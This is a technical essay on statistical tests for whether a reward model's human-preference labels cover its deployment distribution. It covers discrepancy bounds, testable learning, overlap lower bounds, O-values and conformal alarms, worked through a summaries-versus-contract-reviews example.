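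A rival reward with $\theta_a=1$ and $\theta_b=t$ has the same loss on every label, whatever $t$ is. The average predicted preference across all deployment pairs changes by 1.9 percentage points at $t=1$ and 4.3 points at $t=3$. As $t$ grows, the change approaches 5 points, which is half of the 10% of pairs that differ in $b$. The change is zero on held-out labelled pairs.

An ensemble whose members all start with $\theta_b=0$ would show no disagreement on these pairs, but the search immediately finds a rival reward that disagrees. One rival may not reveal all the disagreement. With $t=3$, the rival reverses the choice only in the 100 pairs where the citing response has lower quality. Reversing the other 100 requires a rival that penalizes citations, with $t=-3$. Repeating the search on the remaining pairs, as the Detectron does, finds both rivals.

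Adding 20 labelled pairs that differ only in whether the response cites sources, with choices split 10 to 10, restricts $t$ to between −0.89 and 0.89 under the limit of 1.92. The largest average change then falls from 5 points to 1.7.

For linear rewards with a small tolerance, a formula replaces the search. If $d$ is the difference in features within a deployment pair and $\tau$ the allowed rise in total loss, the score difference can change by at most about

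$$\sqrt{2\tau}\,\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d},$$

which is the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty times a constant. A search adds most for neural reward models, where this formula covers only the final layer.

### Discrepancy and the joint error

The statistical theory behind these tests considers every pair of functions in a class. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the usual definition of discrepancy for a class $\mathcal C$:

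$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal C}(P,Q)=\sup_{f_1,f_2\in\mathcal C}\Big|\Pr_P[f_1\neq f_2]-\Pr_Q[f_1\neq f_2]\Big|.$$

Applied to rewards, this measure is the largest difference on deployment data between two reward functions that fit the labels about equally well. It subtracts the functions' disagreement on $P$ instead of limiting their loss on the labels. A localised version fixes one function, the trained predictor, and varies only the other, which is easier to compute and closer to what a developer wants to know.

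Small discrepancy does not guarantee small error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states the standard bound, which has three terms:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{disc}_{h,\mathcal C}(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\inf_{f\in\mathcal C}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(f)+\mathrm{err}_Q(f)\big].$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that a single function in the class can have on both distributions. It includes errors in deployment, so unlabelled data cannot determine it.

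Suppose a class contains just two rules, "prefer the shorter response" and "prefer the longer response". They disagree on every pair, both in the labels and in deployment, so the discrepancy is zero. All the labels concern summaries, and all the deployment cases are contract reviews. As in the earlier example, people choose the shorter summary 80% of the time and the shorter contract review 30% of the time. The rule "prefer the shorter response" then has 20% error on the labels and 70% in deployment, and $\lambda$ is 90%. If people instead preferred the shorter contract review 80% of the time, the unlabelled deployment data would be the same, but the rule's error would stay at 20% and $\lambda$ would be 40%.

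Noisy preferences make the bound weak even without a shift. If the best reward model in the class misranks 25% of pairs in both samples, $\lambda$ is 50% and the bound is at least 75%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

Stavropoulos removes the first term by training for a different goal. The predictor $h$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr_Q[h\neq f]-\Pr_P[y\neq f]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal C,$$

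where $y$ is the label. Analysts can check this condition, because it involves only labelled cases and unlabelled deployment cases. For any $f$, the deployment error of $h$ is at most $\Pr_Q[h\neq f]+\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$, which is at most $\varepsilon+\mathrm{err}_P(f)+\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$. Choosing the best $f$ gives a bound of $\lambda+\varepsilon$. In the noisy example that is still about 50%, so for human preferences a guarantee of this kind may be no better than a coin toss.

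### Learners that may reject the deployment sample

Instead of bounding the error of a given model, an algorithm can decide whether the deployment sample permits a guarantee at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. It either rejects or returns a predictor, and two conditions must hold with high probability:

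- **Soundness:** if it returns a predictor, that predictor's deployment error is at most $\varepsilon$. When no function in the class fits all the labels, the limit becomes a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment cases have the same distribution as the training cases, it does not reject.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$. Their algorithms assume nothing about the deployment distribution, but they do assume a convenient distribution for the training cases. The table lists some of their results, where $d$ is the number of features. A halfspace is a rule that divides the feature space with a flat boundary, and a homogeneous halfspace is one whose boundary passes through the origin.

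| Functions | Training distribution | Noisy labels allowed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Log-concave, equal variance in every direction | Yes | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal | No | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal, or uniform on features of ±1 | Yes | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform on features of ±1 | Yes | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

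Linear rewards belong in the first row because a linear reward model prefers the first response when $\theta\cdot d_i>0$, which defines a homogeneous halfspace in the feature differences $d_i$. Log-concave distributions, such as the normal distribution, have a single peak and light tails. If the two responses in each labelled pair never differ in whether they cite sources, the data violate the assumption, because the differences have no variance in that direction.

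The algorithm behind the last two rows compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ features. It rejects if any moment differs noticeably between the deployment sample and the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labels and returns the polynomial's sign. This takes time $d^{O(k)}$. For noisy halfspaces with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is of the order of 100, so the algorithm is too slow to use on language-model embeddings. Monotone functions of $d$ binary features are even harder. Ordinary learning takes time of about $2^{\sqrt d}$ for them, ignoring smaller factors, but any learner of this kind needs at least $2^{\Omega(d)}$.

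*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without the assumption on the training distribution, even halfspaces are at least as hard to learn as a class of logical formulas for which researchers have long sought an efficient algorithm. Halfspaces can again be learned efficiently if the learner can request labels for points of its choice inside the training support. The paper also shows how to turn a learner that rejects whole samples into one that rejects single cases, by dividing the feature space into regions and rejecting cases in regions where deployment cases greatly outnumber labelled ones.

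Stavropoulos also determines how many cases a learner needs for his stricter version of the problem. The number depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels. A learner needs more data before it can accept when the class is more flexible.

### Regression and neural networks

These results concern yes-or-no answers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends them to functions with numerical outputs, including neural networks. The paper uses root mean squared error, and an accepted predictor's deployment error is at most the best training error in the class plus $\lambda + \varepsilon$.

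To test the deployment sample, the algorithm represents each case by a set of features, which are its similarities to reference cases from both the labelled and deployment samples. It then averages the products of pairs of features within each sample and compares the averages. It rejects the deployment sample if some combination of features varies much more there than in the labelled sample. For example, it would reject a deployment sample in which only some cases cite sources if the labelled cases don't vary in this way.

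For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the labels and $1/\varepsilon$, provided the training inputs have bounded length and satisfy a technical condition on their tails. For general networks of depth $t$ with $k$ units in the first hidden layer, the running time contains the factor $2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon)}$. With $k=4{,}096$, the $k\sqrt k$ term in the exponent is 262,144. The method might suit a small network on top of frozen embeddings, but not a whole language model.

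It also needs numerical targets, so it suits reward models trained on ratings better than those trained on comparisons. And it assumes that the labels are not too extreme in either training or deployment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. Ratings from 1 to 5 automatically satisfy this assumption, but for an unbounded reward, it cannot be checked with unlabelled data.

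### How flexible the rival should be

The results of all these methods depend on which functions are allowed as alternatives. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane whose true classes are separated by a quadratic boundary. One unlabelled group lies close to the training points and another lies farther away. Straight boundaries that fit the training points all agree on both groups. Quadratic boundaries that fit them can disagree on the far group but not the near one, and more complex curves can disagree on both. The same labels therefore cover both groups, only the near one, or neither, depending on which boundaries are allowed.

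Choosing which class of rewards to search requires a judgement about which ones are plausible. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that a class too simple to contain the truth will often fit the labels poorly, and the poor fit is a warning sign. This sign is less reliable with human preferences, because when a reward model misranks a quarter of held-out pairs, the model may be too simple or the labels may be noisy.

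Rosenfeld and Garg found that rivals using all of a classifier's internal features never gave an invalid bound. For ordinary training, however, these bounds were off by 28 points on average, compared with 15 points for rivals restricted to the classifier's outputs. As the features were cut down to a few principal components, the bounds became even tighter and eventually invalid. Rivals with too few features fitted the source data much more slowly, and Rosenfeld and Garg used this as a rough sign that the class of rivals had become too narrow.

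The 2024 paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues defines the set of functions to search as a neighbourhood around the trained predictor. A small neighbourhood makes the discrepancy easier to test, but training must then guarantee that the correct function lies inside it. For some function classes, a small neighbourhood also lets the learner accept harmless shifts, whereas the completeness condition alone would allow it to reject any shift.

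In variant B, a linear rival on a frozen embedding that merges contracts with summaries cannot reverse its preferences on contracts without also reversing them on summaries. The 1,000 labelled comparisons of summaries prevent that, so the search finds no ambiguity. A rival made by fine-tuning the whole language model can learn to recognise contracts and reverse all 40 pairs, but with enough training it can also memorise and reverse every other deployment pair. Ginsberg and colleagues saw this with 100 photographs per sample. The gap in disagreement between deployment and held-out data peaked after about 50 training batches, and further training pushed disagreement towards 100% on both.

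Splitting the deployment sample helps to separate real ambiguity from memorisation. The analyst trains the rival on half of the deployment pairs and counts disagreement on the other half, where memorised reversals should mostly disappear. Ginsberg and colleagues use unseen cases this way in their theoretical result, but they dropped the split in practice because they had only 10 to 50 cases. A developer with 2,000 cases has enough to split. In variant B, a rival that has learned to reverse its preferences on 20 contract pairs will probably also reverse them on the 20 held out, because no label contradicts the reversal. In variant A, the 20 labelled contract pairs contradict it, and together they outweigh all the deployment pairs.

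## Why finite samples cannot show that support is complete

In variant B, a search for rival rewards shows that the labels do not determine the reward for contract reviews. Even when that search and the other tests find nothing, a developer needs further assumptions to conclude from a finite sample that the labels cover deployment. A sample can miss a rare region entirely. When there are very many possible kinds of case, two samples can also look the same whether their distributions are identical or do not overlap at all.

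### How rare an unlabelled task could be

The analysts in variant B count no contract reviews among 20,000 labelled comparisons. If contracts have probability $p$ under the labelled distribution, the chance of that count is $(1-p)^{20{,}000}$. It stays above 5% for every $p$ up to about 0.015%, so 0.015% is the 95% upper confidence limit. As a quick rule, the limit is 3 divided by the number of labels. Contracts make up 2% of deployment, so their density ratio is at least

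$$\frac{2\%}{0.015\%}\approx 133.$$

The count of zero does not rule out a ratio of 133, a ratio of a million or an infinite ratio. It has only a 5% chance of occurring at a ratio of 133, but it is almost certain at a million and certain at an infinite ratio, so the developer cannot use it to distinguish the last two. Whether the ratio is finite matters for what the developer does next. If the true share is 0.015%, another 20,000 labels collected in the same way would include about three contract reviews, and if it is zero they would include none. In variant B, the labelling guidelines exclude legal documents, so the ratio is infinite. Developers can therefore use records of how they collected the labels to establish that support is missing, even though they cannot establish this from counts.

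The limit of 0.015% holds only if the analysts chose the region without looking at the labelled sample. If they search 1,000 candidate regions and report an empty one, they need a limit that holds for all 1,000, which is about 0.05%. The ratio for contracts is then only known to be above 40. If they instead use half of the labels to find the region with a classifier and count how many of the other half fall in it, the limit is 0.03% and the ratio is above 67.

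The deployment sample can miss rare tasks too. A task that makes up 0.1% of deployment has a 13.5% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000 cases, since $0.999^{2000}\approx 0.135$. In a service with a million conversations a month, that task accounts for 1,000 of them. Analysts need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the task at least once.

Many rare tasks can together make up a large gap. Suppose deployment includes 200 tasks with a share of 0.01% each, which add up to 2%, as much as contract review. On average, 164 of the 200 are absent from a sample of 2,000, but the sample can still be used to estimate their combined share. A task with probability $p$ adds $np(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected number of tasks that appear exactly once among $n$ cases, and $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected share of deployment that the sample has missed. The number of tasks seen once, divided by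 $n$, therefore estimates the missed share. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, about 33 of the rare tasks appear once, which gives an estimate of $33/2000\approx 1.6\%$, matching the combined share of the 164 absent tasks.

The estimate does not identify the missing tasks or show whether any labels cover them. It also requires analysts to decide what counts as the same task.

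### Samples that never coincide

The problem is worse when analysts describe cases by many features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) possible combinations of feature values, or cells.

Suppose labelled cases fall evenly over a randomly chosen half of the $K$ cells. Deployment cases may fall evenly over the same half (the matching case), which makes the density ratio exactly 1, or evenly over the other half (the disjoint case), where no label covers any of them.

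Only a cell that appears in both samples can rule out the disjoint case. With $n$ labelled and $m$ deployment cases, the matching case produces $2nm/K$ shared pairs on average, and the chance of none is about

$$e^{-2nm/K}.$$

With 20,000 labelled cases, 2,000 deployment cases and 30 features, this chance is 93%. The two samples then have no cells in common, exactly as they would if the supports were disjoint. Repeats within one sample do not help tell the two situations apart, because they are equally common in both.

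This argument applies to every test, including classifiers and kernel tests. The table shows the resulting limits for the running example's sample sizes. Its last column gives the highest probability any test could have of detecting disjoint supports if it raised an alarm in 5% of matching cases.

| Yes-or-no features | Cells | Shared pairs expected in the matching case | Chance of no shared cell in the matching case | Best possible detection rate |
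|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 76 | practically 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.4 | 9% | 54% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.07 | 93% | 5.4% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.00007 | 99.99% | 5.0% |

At 30 features, the best test is barely better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. In general, $nm$ must be of order $K$. With 40 features and samples of equal size, each sample would need about 740,000 cases to give one shared pair on average.

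A classifier normally does better than this by generalising from some cells to others. It cannot do so in this construction because the cells were assigned at random, so a cell's neighbours carry no information about it.

### Lower bounds for learning

In 2012 Ben-David and Urner used a similar construction to show how hard domain adaptation is, the task of learning from labels drawn under one distribution and predicting under another. They began with the Left/Right problem, in which an algorithm receives three samples, L, R and M, and must decide whether M came from the same distribution as L or as R. As *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) restates their lemma, for any sample sizes and any required success rate above 50%, there is a finite set of cases on which no algorithm reaches that rate.

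A Left/Right problem becomes a domain adaptation problem if we label every case in L with 0 and every case in R with 1, and use all but one case of M as the unlabelled deployment sample. A learner that can correctly label the held-back case has solved the Left/Right problem, so domain adaptation is at least as hard.

Redko and colleagues give the resulting theorem in their survey. With $K$ possible cases, no learner can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the two samples together number fewer than

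$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,K}.$$

For $K=2^{30}$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 25,400, and the running example has 22,000 cases. With 40 features it is about 810,000.

The theorem holds under conditions that look very favourable. Covariate shift holds and the density ratio never exceeds 2, so overlap is complete. All deployment cases have the same correct answer, so one deployment label would be enough to solve the problem. Learning can still fail. Suppose that labelled cases fall evenly over all $K$ cells, that a random half of the cells have the answer 1, and that deployment uses either only those cells or only the others. A learner has to find out which half deployment uses, and it learns nothing about this until a deployment case and a labelled case fall in the same cell.

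*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects that the theorem shows only that some domain-adaptation problems are hard, and that the proof does not cover the relevant ones, which a learner could solve efficiently if there were no shift. This is a good objection, because in the example above 20,000 labels would not teach a learner the answers in new cells even without a shift. If a reward model does learn the labelled distribution well and the density ratio is at most $B$, its deployment error is at most $B$ times its labelled error. At $B=2$, a reward model that misranks 20% of labelled pairs would misrank at most 40% of deployment pairs. But this bound is reassuring only if we know $B$, and the same samples cannot confirm it.

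Smoothness weakens the lower bound but does not remove it. Ben-David and Urner also considered $d$ features between 0 and 1 and assumed that cases with opposite answers lie at least $1/\lambda$ apart. The number of cases needed is then at least

$$\sqrt{(\lambda+1)^d\,(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))}.$$

With $\lambda=2$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this is about 190 cases for 10 features, 46,000 for 20 and 11 million for 30.

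### Strict overlap becomes implausible as features are added

The lower bounds concern what analysts can learn when overlap holds. D'Amour and colleagues instead study how similar the two distributions must be for strict overlap to hold. Their main theorem limits the difference between the average features of the two samples.

The proof is simple for the limit that matters here, $w(z)\le B$. Let $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ be the average feature vectors of labelled and deployment cases, and let $a$ be a vector of length 1. Because $w$ converts labelled averages to deployment averages and itself averages 1,

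$$a\cdot(\mu_Q-\mu_P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)\;a\cdot(\phi-\mu_P)\big].$$

The right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of $w$ times the standard deviation of $a\cdot\phi$ over labelled cases. Since $0\le w\le B$ and $w$ averages 1, the average of $w^2$ is at most $B$, so the variance of $w$ is at most $B-1$. Let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation of the labelled features in any direction. Choosing $a$ to point along the difference in averages gives

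$$\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|\le\sigma\sqrt{B-1},\qquad \frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_Q^{(k)}-\mu_P^{(k)}\big|\le\frac{\sigma\sqrt{B-1}}{\sqrt p}.$$

The limit on the total difference does not grow with the number of features $p$, so the average difference per feature has to shrink as $p$ grows. If the features are independent with variance 1 and $B=19$, the average difference is at most 0.42 standard deviations with 100 features, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.07 with 4,096.

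The result also implies that if every feature shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, a change too small to notice in any single feature, the largest density ratio is at least 2 with 100 features, 11 with 1,000 and 42 with 4,096.

D'Amour and colleagues prove a matching result for the KL divergence. If each sample makes up half the pool, strict overlap with $\eta=0.05$ limits the total divergence to 2.65 nats, regardless of the number of features. A sequence's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, so a 300-token response can differ from the labelled responses by only 0.009 nats per token on average. In the earlier example, where each token became 5% more likely, the difference was 0.049 nats per token. Strict overlap at a ratio of 19 therefore fails for raw text after even mild training.

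Ghosh and Cruz Cortés (2018), in *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation*, study overlap in the limit of infinitely many jointly normal features. Two such distributions either overlap, meaning they give zero probability to exactly the same regions, or are completely separated. Suppose both have the same covariance, with variance $c_j$ along the $j$-th principal direction, and their means differ by $a_j$ along that direction. They overlap if $\sum_j a_j^2/c_j$ is finite and separate completely if it is infinite. A constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every new independent feature adds 0.01 to the sum per feature, so the sum is infinite and the distributions separate completely.

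With that shift, separation is nearly complete at a few thousand features. The best classifier has a balanced accuracy of 69% with 100 features, 94% with 1,000 and 99.93% with 4,096. D'Amour and colleagues also show that this limits trimming, the practice of discarding cases where overlap is poor. The share of a pool with $\tilde\eta\le e(z)\le 1-\tilde\eta$ is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by $\tilde\eta$. With $\tilde\eta=0.05$ and 4,096 features, trimming keeps at most 1.4% of the cases.

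This makes it harder to choose features for a reward model. A rich embedding can make almost every deployment case look unsupported, while a short list of features can make contract reviews look like summaries, as in the earlier example.

The theorem's limit on the average difference per feature grows with $\sigma$, which is large when the features are strongly correlated. If half of the total variance of 4,096 features lies along one direction, $\sigma$ is about 45 and the average difference can be as large as 3 standard deviations, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. This matters for language models because the restriction applies to features that each add separate information, and a text embedding may have far fewer than 4,096 of those.

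### Why distance tests lose power

Adding features makes a test more powerful when a shift affects every feature slightly, because the evidence adds up. If the shift affects only one feature, the others add noise.

One test measures the squared distance between the average features of the two samples. If one feature shifts by 0.1 standard deviations and the others do not change, the expected squared distance increases by 0.01 whatever the number of features $p$, while the random variation in the distance grows like $\sqrt p$. The table gives the probability that the test detects the shift with 20,000 labelled and 2,000 deployment cases, assuming independent normal features with known variance and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

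| Number of features | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 7% |

Gaussian kernel tests behave similarly. With many independent features, the squared distances between cases are nearly equal. If the analyst sets the kernel's width to a typical distance, as is usual, the kernel is close to a linear function of the squared distance, and the test mostly compares averages.

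Distances between individual cases have the same weakness. With 4,096 independent features of variance 1, the squared distance between two labelled cases averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181. A deployment case five standard deviations from the average on one feature adds only 25 to the squared distance, so its distance to any labelled case looks ordinary, although such a value would occur less than once in a million labelled cases.

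Some distances miss a complete lack of overlap even with one feature. Redko and colleagues describe an example by Ben-David and co-authors in which labelled cases lie at odd multiples of a small spacing between 0 and 1, and deployment cases lie at even multiples. The answer is 0 for every labelled case and 1 for every deployment case, so a rule that always answers 0 fits the labels perfectly and is wrong on all of deployment. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions. With a spacing of 0.01, the probability of any interval differs by at most about 0.02 between the two distributions. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the shares of cases below each value, needs a difference of about 0.03 at these sample sizes. Listing the values would reveal the problem, because only about 100 are possible and the two samples share none.

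Analysts can recover statistical power by testing the feature that changed, for instance after training a classifier to find it. This works when the classifier has enough data to learn which feature changed, and a task with 40 deployment cases provides little.

### Tests that can only refute overlap

Medical and social researchers face the same problem when they check whether treated and untreated patients are comparable. Ma et al., in *Testing limited overlap*, note that applied studies commonly judge overlap by eye, from a histogram or density curve of the estimated probability of treatment. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, criticise this because the plot depends on the model used for the estimates. Measuring overlap by the most extreme estimate is no better, because that estimate can be far too high or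 far too low even with large samples and a correct, simple model.

They replace the picture with a number that has a guarantee. Let $O^*$ be the largest value for which $O^*\le e(z)\le 1-O^*$ holds for all cases. An O-value $\hat O$ is an upper confidence limit for it:

$$\Pr(O^*\le\hat O)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one is not evidence of good overlap, just as a large p-value does not confirm a null hypothesis. An O-value of 0.5 is always valid but gives no information about overlap.

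To compute an O-value, analysts split the pooled data in two and train any classifier on one half to predict which sample a case came from. They then replace each case in the other half with its classifier score. This merges cases that share a score, which can only make overlap look better, so an upper limit on the overlap of the scores is also an upper limit on the overlap of the original cases. The result is weaker if the classifier is bad, but still valid. The only assumption about the data is that the cases are independent draws from the pooled distribution.

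Lei and colleagues then derive upper bounds on the overlap of the scores from quantities that are easier to estimate than the density ratio. The four versions use differences in average scores, tail probabilities, ranks and classification error. The first applies D'Amour and colleagues' theorem in reverse, as above, so a large difference in averages implies a large density ratio somewhere.

Ordinary two-sample tests, by contrast, also detect harmless differences. If $e(z)$ varies between 0.4 and 0.6, overlap is excellent, but a test with a large enough sample will still reject equality. In the same case, an O-value stays at or above 0.4 with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

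Reward labels require two adjustments. $O^*$ falls when either sample is scarce somewhere, but only scarce labels matter here, so analysts should use only the limit on the upper side. The pool also contains ten labelled cases for each deployment case, which keeps $O^*$ at or below $1/11$ even when the distributions are identical. Reporting a lower limit on the largest density ratio is clearer.

In variant B, suppose the classifier isolates contracts and the analysts fix its cut-off before looking at the second half of the data. In that half, 20 of 1,000 deployment cases and none of 10,000 labelled cases fall above the cut-off. With 95% confidence, the region above the cut-off contains at least 1.2% of the deployment distribution and at most 0.037% of the labelled distribution, so the density ratio is at least 33 somewhere, which refutes strict overlap at $B=19$.

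In its simplest form, the version based on average scores has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with these samples, so it would not detect the 2-point difference that contracts produce. A standard confidence band for the deployment scores, one of the tools Lei and colleagues use for tail probabilities, checks all cut-offs at once and has a margin of about 4 points. They also give sharper methods, which would be better for small regions.

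No method can guarantee from a finite sample that support is complete. Lei and colleagues explain that $e(z)$ can always take an extreme value in a region so small that the data rarely fall there. Suppose a deployment distribution overlaps perfectly with the reward training distribution, and we change it so that 0.001% of cases fall in a region labellers could never have seen. A sample of 2,000 cases has a 98% chance of containing none of them. A procedure that certifies complete support in 90% of such samples when support is complete will therefore also certify it in at least 88% of samples after this change.

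A region that makes up 0.001% of deployment usually has little effect on an average over deployment. But reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more common, so if the reward model overrates responses in that region, its share can grow quickly after the analysts take their sample.

The data can confirm overlap only between categories that the analysts define in advance. In variant A, the density ratio for contract review lies between 12 and 34, and the data support both limits. If all 2,000 sampled deployment cases fall into a list of 50 tasks, then with 95% confidence at most 0.15% of deployment lies outside the list. Neither result covers differences within a task. For example, 20 contract-review labels on English leases provide no evidence about Japanese licensing agreements.

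### Whether real text escapes the argument

The coincidence argument assumes that cases are spread evenly over a billion cells, but real requests are not. People often ask similar questions, features of text are strongly correlated, and a few summaries such as task, language and length may account for most of the variation. One could therefore argue that the effective number of cells is small enough for 20,000 labels to cover.

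The reply is right about common requests. Suppose 90% of both samples falls evenly over 1,000 common cells. Each cell then has about 18 labels, so a missing one would be obvious. Suppose the other 10% is spread over half of $2^{30}$ cells, as before. This tail contains 2,000 labelled cases and 200 deployment cases. Even if both tails cover the same half, the chance that the two samples share any tail cell is only 0.07%. The analysts therefore cannot tell whether the labels cover all of deployment or only 90% of it.

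Low-dimensional structure therefore helps most where labels are already dense. Estimates of that structure come from the same samples, so they describe the cases common enough to measure. Finding that embeddings of labelled text lie close to a 10-dimensional surface does not show that embeddings of contract reviews do too.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a more specific assumption that restores overlap. Suppose a summary $b(z)$ captures everything that differs between the two samples, so that labelled and deployment cases with the same summary have the same feature distribution. The density ratio then depends only on $b(z)$, and strict overlap in the summary implies strict overlap in all the features. For example, if a launch changes the mix of tasks but not the distribution of requests within each task, the density ratio for each case is the ratio of its task's shares in the two samples,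 which analysts can estimate from counts.

Analysts can test this assumption by comparing the samples within each task. A difference refutes the assumption but, as with overlap, finding none does not confirm it. The assumption is most plausible when new users arrive and the assistant stays the same. Reinforcement learning normally breaks it by changing the responses within every task. In variant B, the summary would have to include the task, and no contract labels exist, so overlap fails in the summary too.

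Assumptions about the reward can also reduce how much overlap is needed. If the true reward depends only on certain features, overlap in those features is enough, but checking that those features are sufficient requires deployment labels.

Smoothness is an assumption of this kind, and it comes with explicit sample sizes. Redko and colleagues report a result for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each deployment case the answer of the closest labelled one. Suppose opposite answers lie at least $1/\lambda$ apart and the density ratio is at most $1/C$. Then the rule reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of labels is at least

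$$\left(\frac{4\lambda\sqrt d}{C\varepsilon\delta}\right)^{d+1}.$$

With two features, $\lambda=2$, $C=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 12 billion labels. That many labels are sufficient, and far fewer may be enough, but the guarantee is of no use in the running example. Another method in the survey divides the feature space into small boxes, discards labels in boxes that no deployment case reaches and trains on the rest. If cases with opposite answers are at least a fixed distance apart, the method needs enough unlabelled cases to cover the boxes that deployment cases reach. With boxes of side $0.5/\sqrt d$, the feature space has 8 boxes for two features and about 100 million for ten.

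Both guarantees assume a limit on the density ratio, so neither can establish it. Labelled data can partly test smoothness, because two nearly identical cases with opposite labels refute it. With human preferences, though, the opposite labels may be noise. The guarantees for restricted classes of reward functions, discussed in the previous section, also depend on assumptions about the labelled distribution or the class.

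Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case results like those of Ben-David and Urner give too much weight to rare, hard problems. They assume that problems, each consisting of a labelled distribution, a deployment distribution and a correct rule, are drawn from a probability distribution, and they measure a learner by its average error over that distribution. This makes many problems easier, and the best possible learner under this measure assigns each case the answer that is most probable given the samples.

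Missing support is still a problem from this viewpoint. Dong and colleagues point out that even infinite samples would reveal the two distributions but would reveal the correct rule only on the support of the labelled one. Elsewhere, the learner's beliefs come from the assumed distribution. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the standard for good summaries also applies to contract reviews, and a 20% chance that the opposite ranking is right. The best learner applies the standard for summaries and has an expected error of 20% on contract pairs. More summary labels or unlabelled contracts do not change that figure unless they provide evidence about the link between the tasks. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted answer, which here is 0.72 bits out of a maximum of 1, and prove that it sets a lower limit on the error of any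 learner. The entropy is useful for making an assumption explicit, but it depends on the 80%, which the samples do not test.

One assumption rests on how developers collect the labels instead of on the data. If they draw a share $\alpha$ of the labelled cases at random from deployment, the labelled distribution gives every region at least $\alpha$ times its deployment probability, so

$$w(z)\le\frac1\alpha\quad\text{for every case.}$$

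With 200 such cases among 20,000 labels, $\alpha$ is 1% and the density ratio cannot exceed 100. This bound holds for any number and choice of features, including raw text. Developers can verify it by checking their own sampling procedure, without a statistical test. The bound no longer applies once deployment changes, for example after more reinforcement learning. It also does not ensure that every region has labels. A task that makes up 0.1% of deployment would get on average 0.2 labels from the 200 random cases.

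## Setting alarms and checking them with expert labels

If developers choose 200 deployment cases at random to label in variant B, only about four will concern contract review. That is too few to measure the reward model's accuracy on contracts, so it helps to use a score to choose which cases experts see. When analysts turn the score into an alarm, held-out labelled data are enough to control how often it goes off on familiar cases, but only expert judgements on deployment cases can show whether it finds wrong rewards.

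### A threshold from held-out labels

Let $s(z)$ be any score that rises as a case becomes less like the labelled ones. The analyst computes it for $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training the reward model or the score. Each new case then gets a conformal p-value:

$$p(z)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(z_i)\ge s(z)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 held-out cases score at least as high as the new case, its p-value is $10/1000=0.01$. Raising an alarm whenever $p\le 0.05$ is almost the same as setting the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out cases exceed.

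*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works for any score. If the new case comes from the labelled distribution, its score is equally likely to take any position among the $n+1$ scores, so the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. A random number generator that flagged 5% of cases, whether familiar cases or contract reviews, would satisfy it.

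It also holds only for the mix of cases in the labelled data. Suppose the alarm goes off on 20% of familiar coding questions and 3.3% of everything else. If coding makes up 10% of the labelled cases, the overall alarm rate is 5%. If coding rises to 40% of cases in deployment, the rate doubles to 10%, even though thousands of labels cover coding.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets the analyst might have drawn, so the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that gives the exact distribution of the true false-alarm rate. With 1,000 held-out cases and a nominal rate of 5%, the true rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of held-out sets. With a nominal rate of 1%, the range is 0.5% to 1.7%, which is much wider relative to the nominal rate because only about ten held-out cases determine the threshold.

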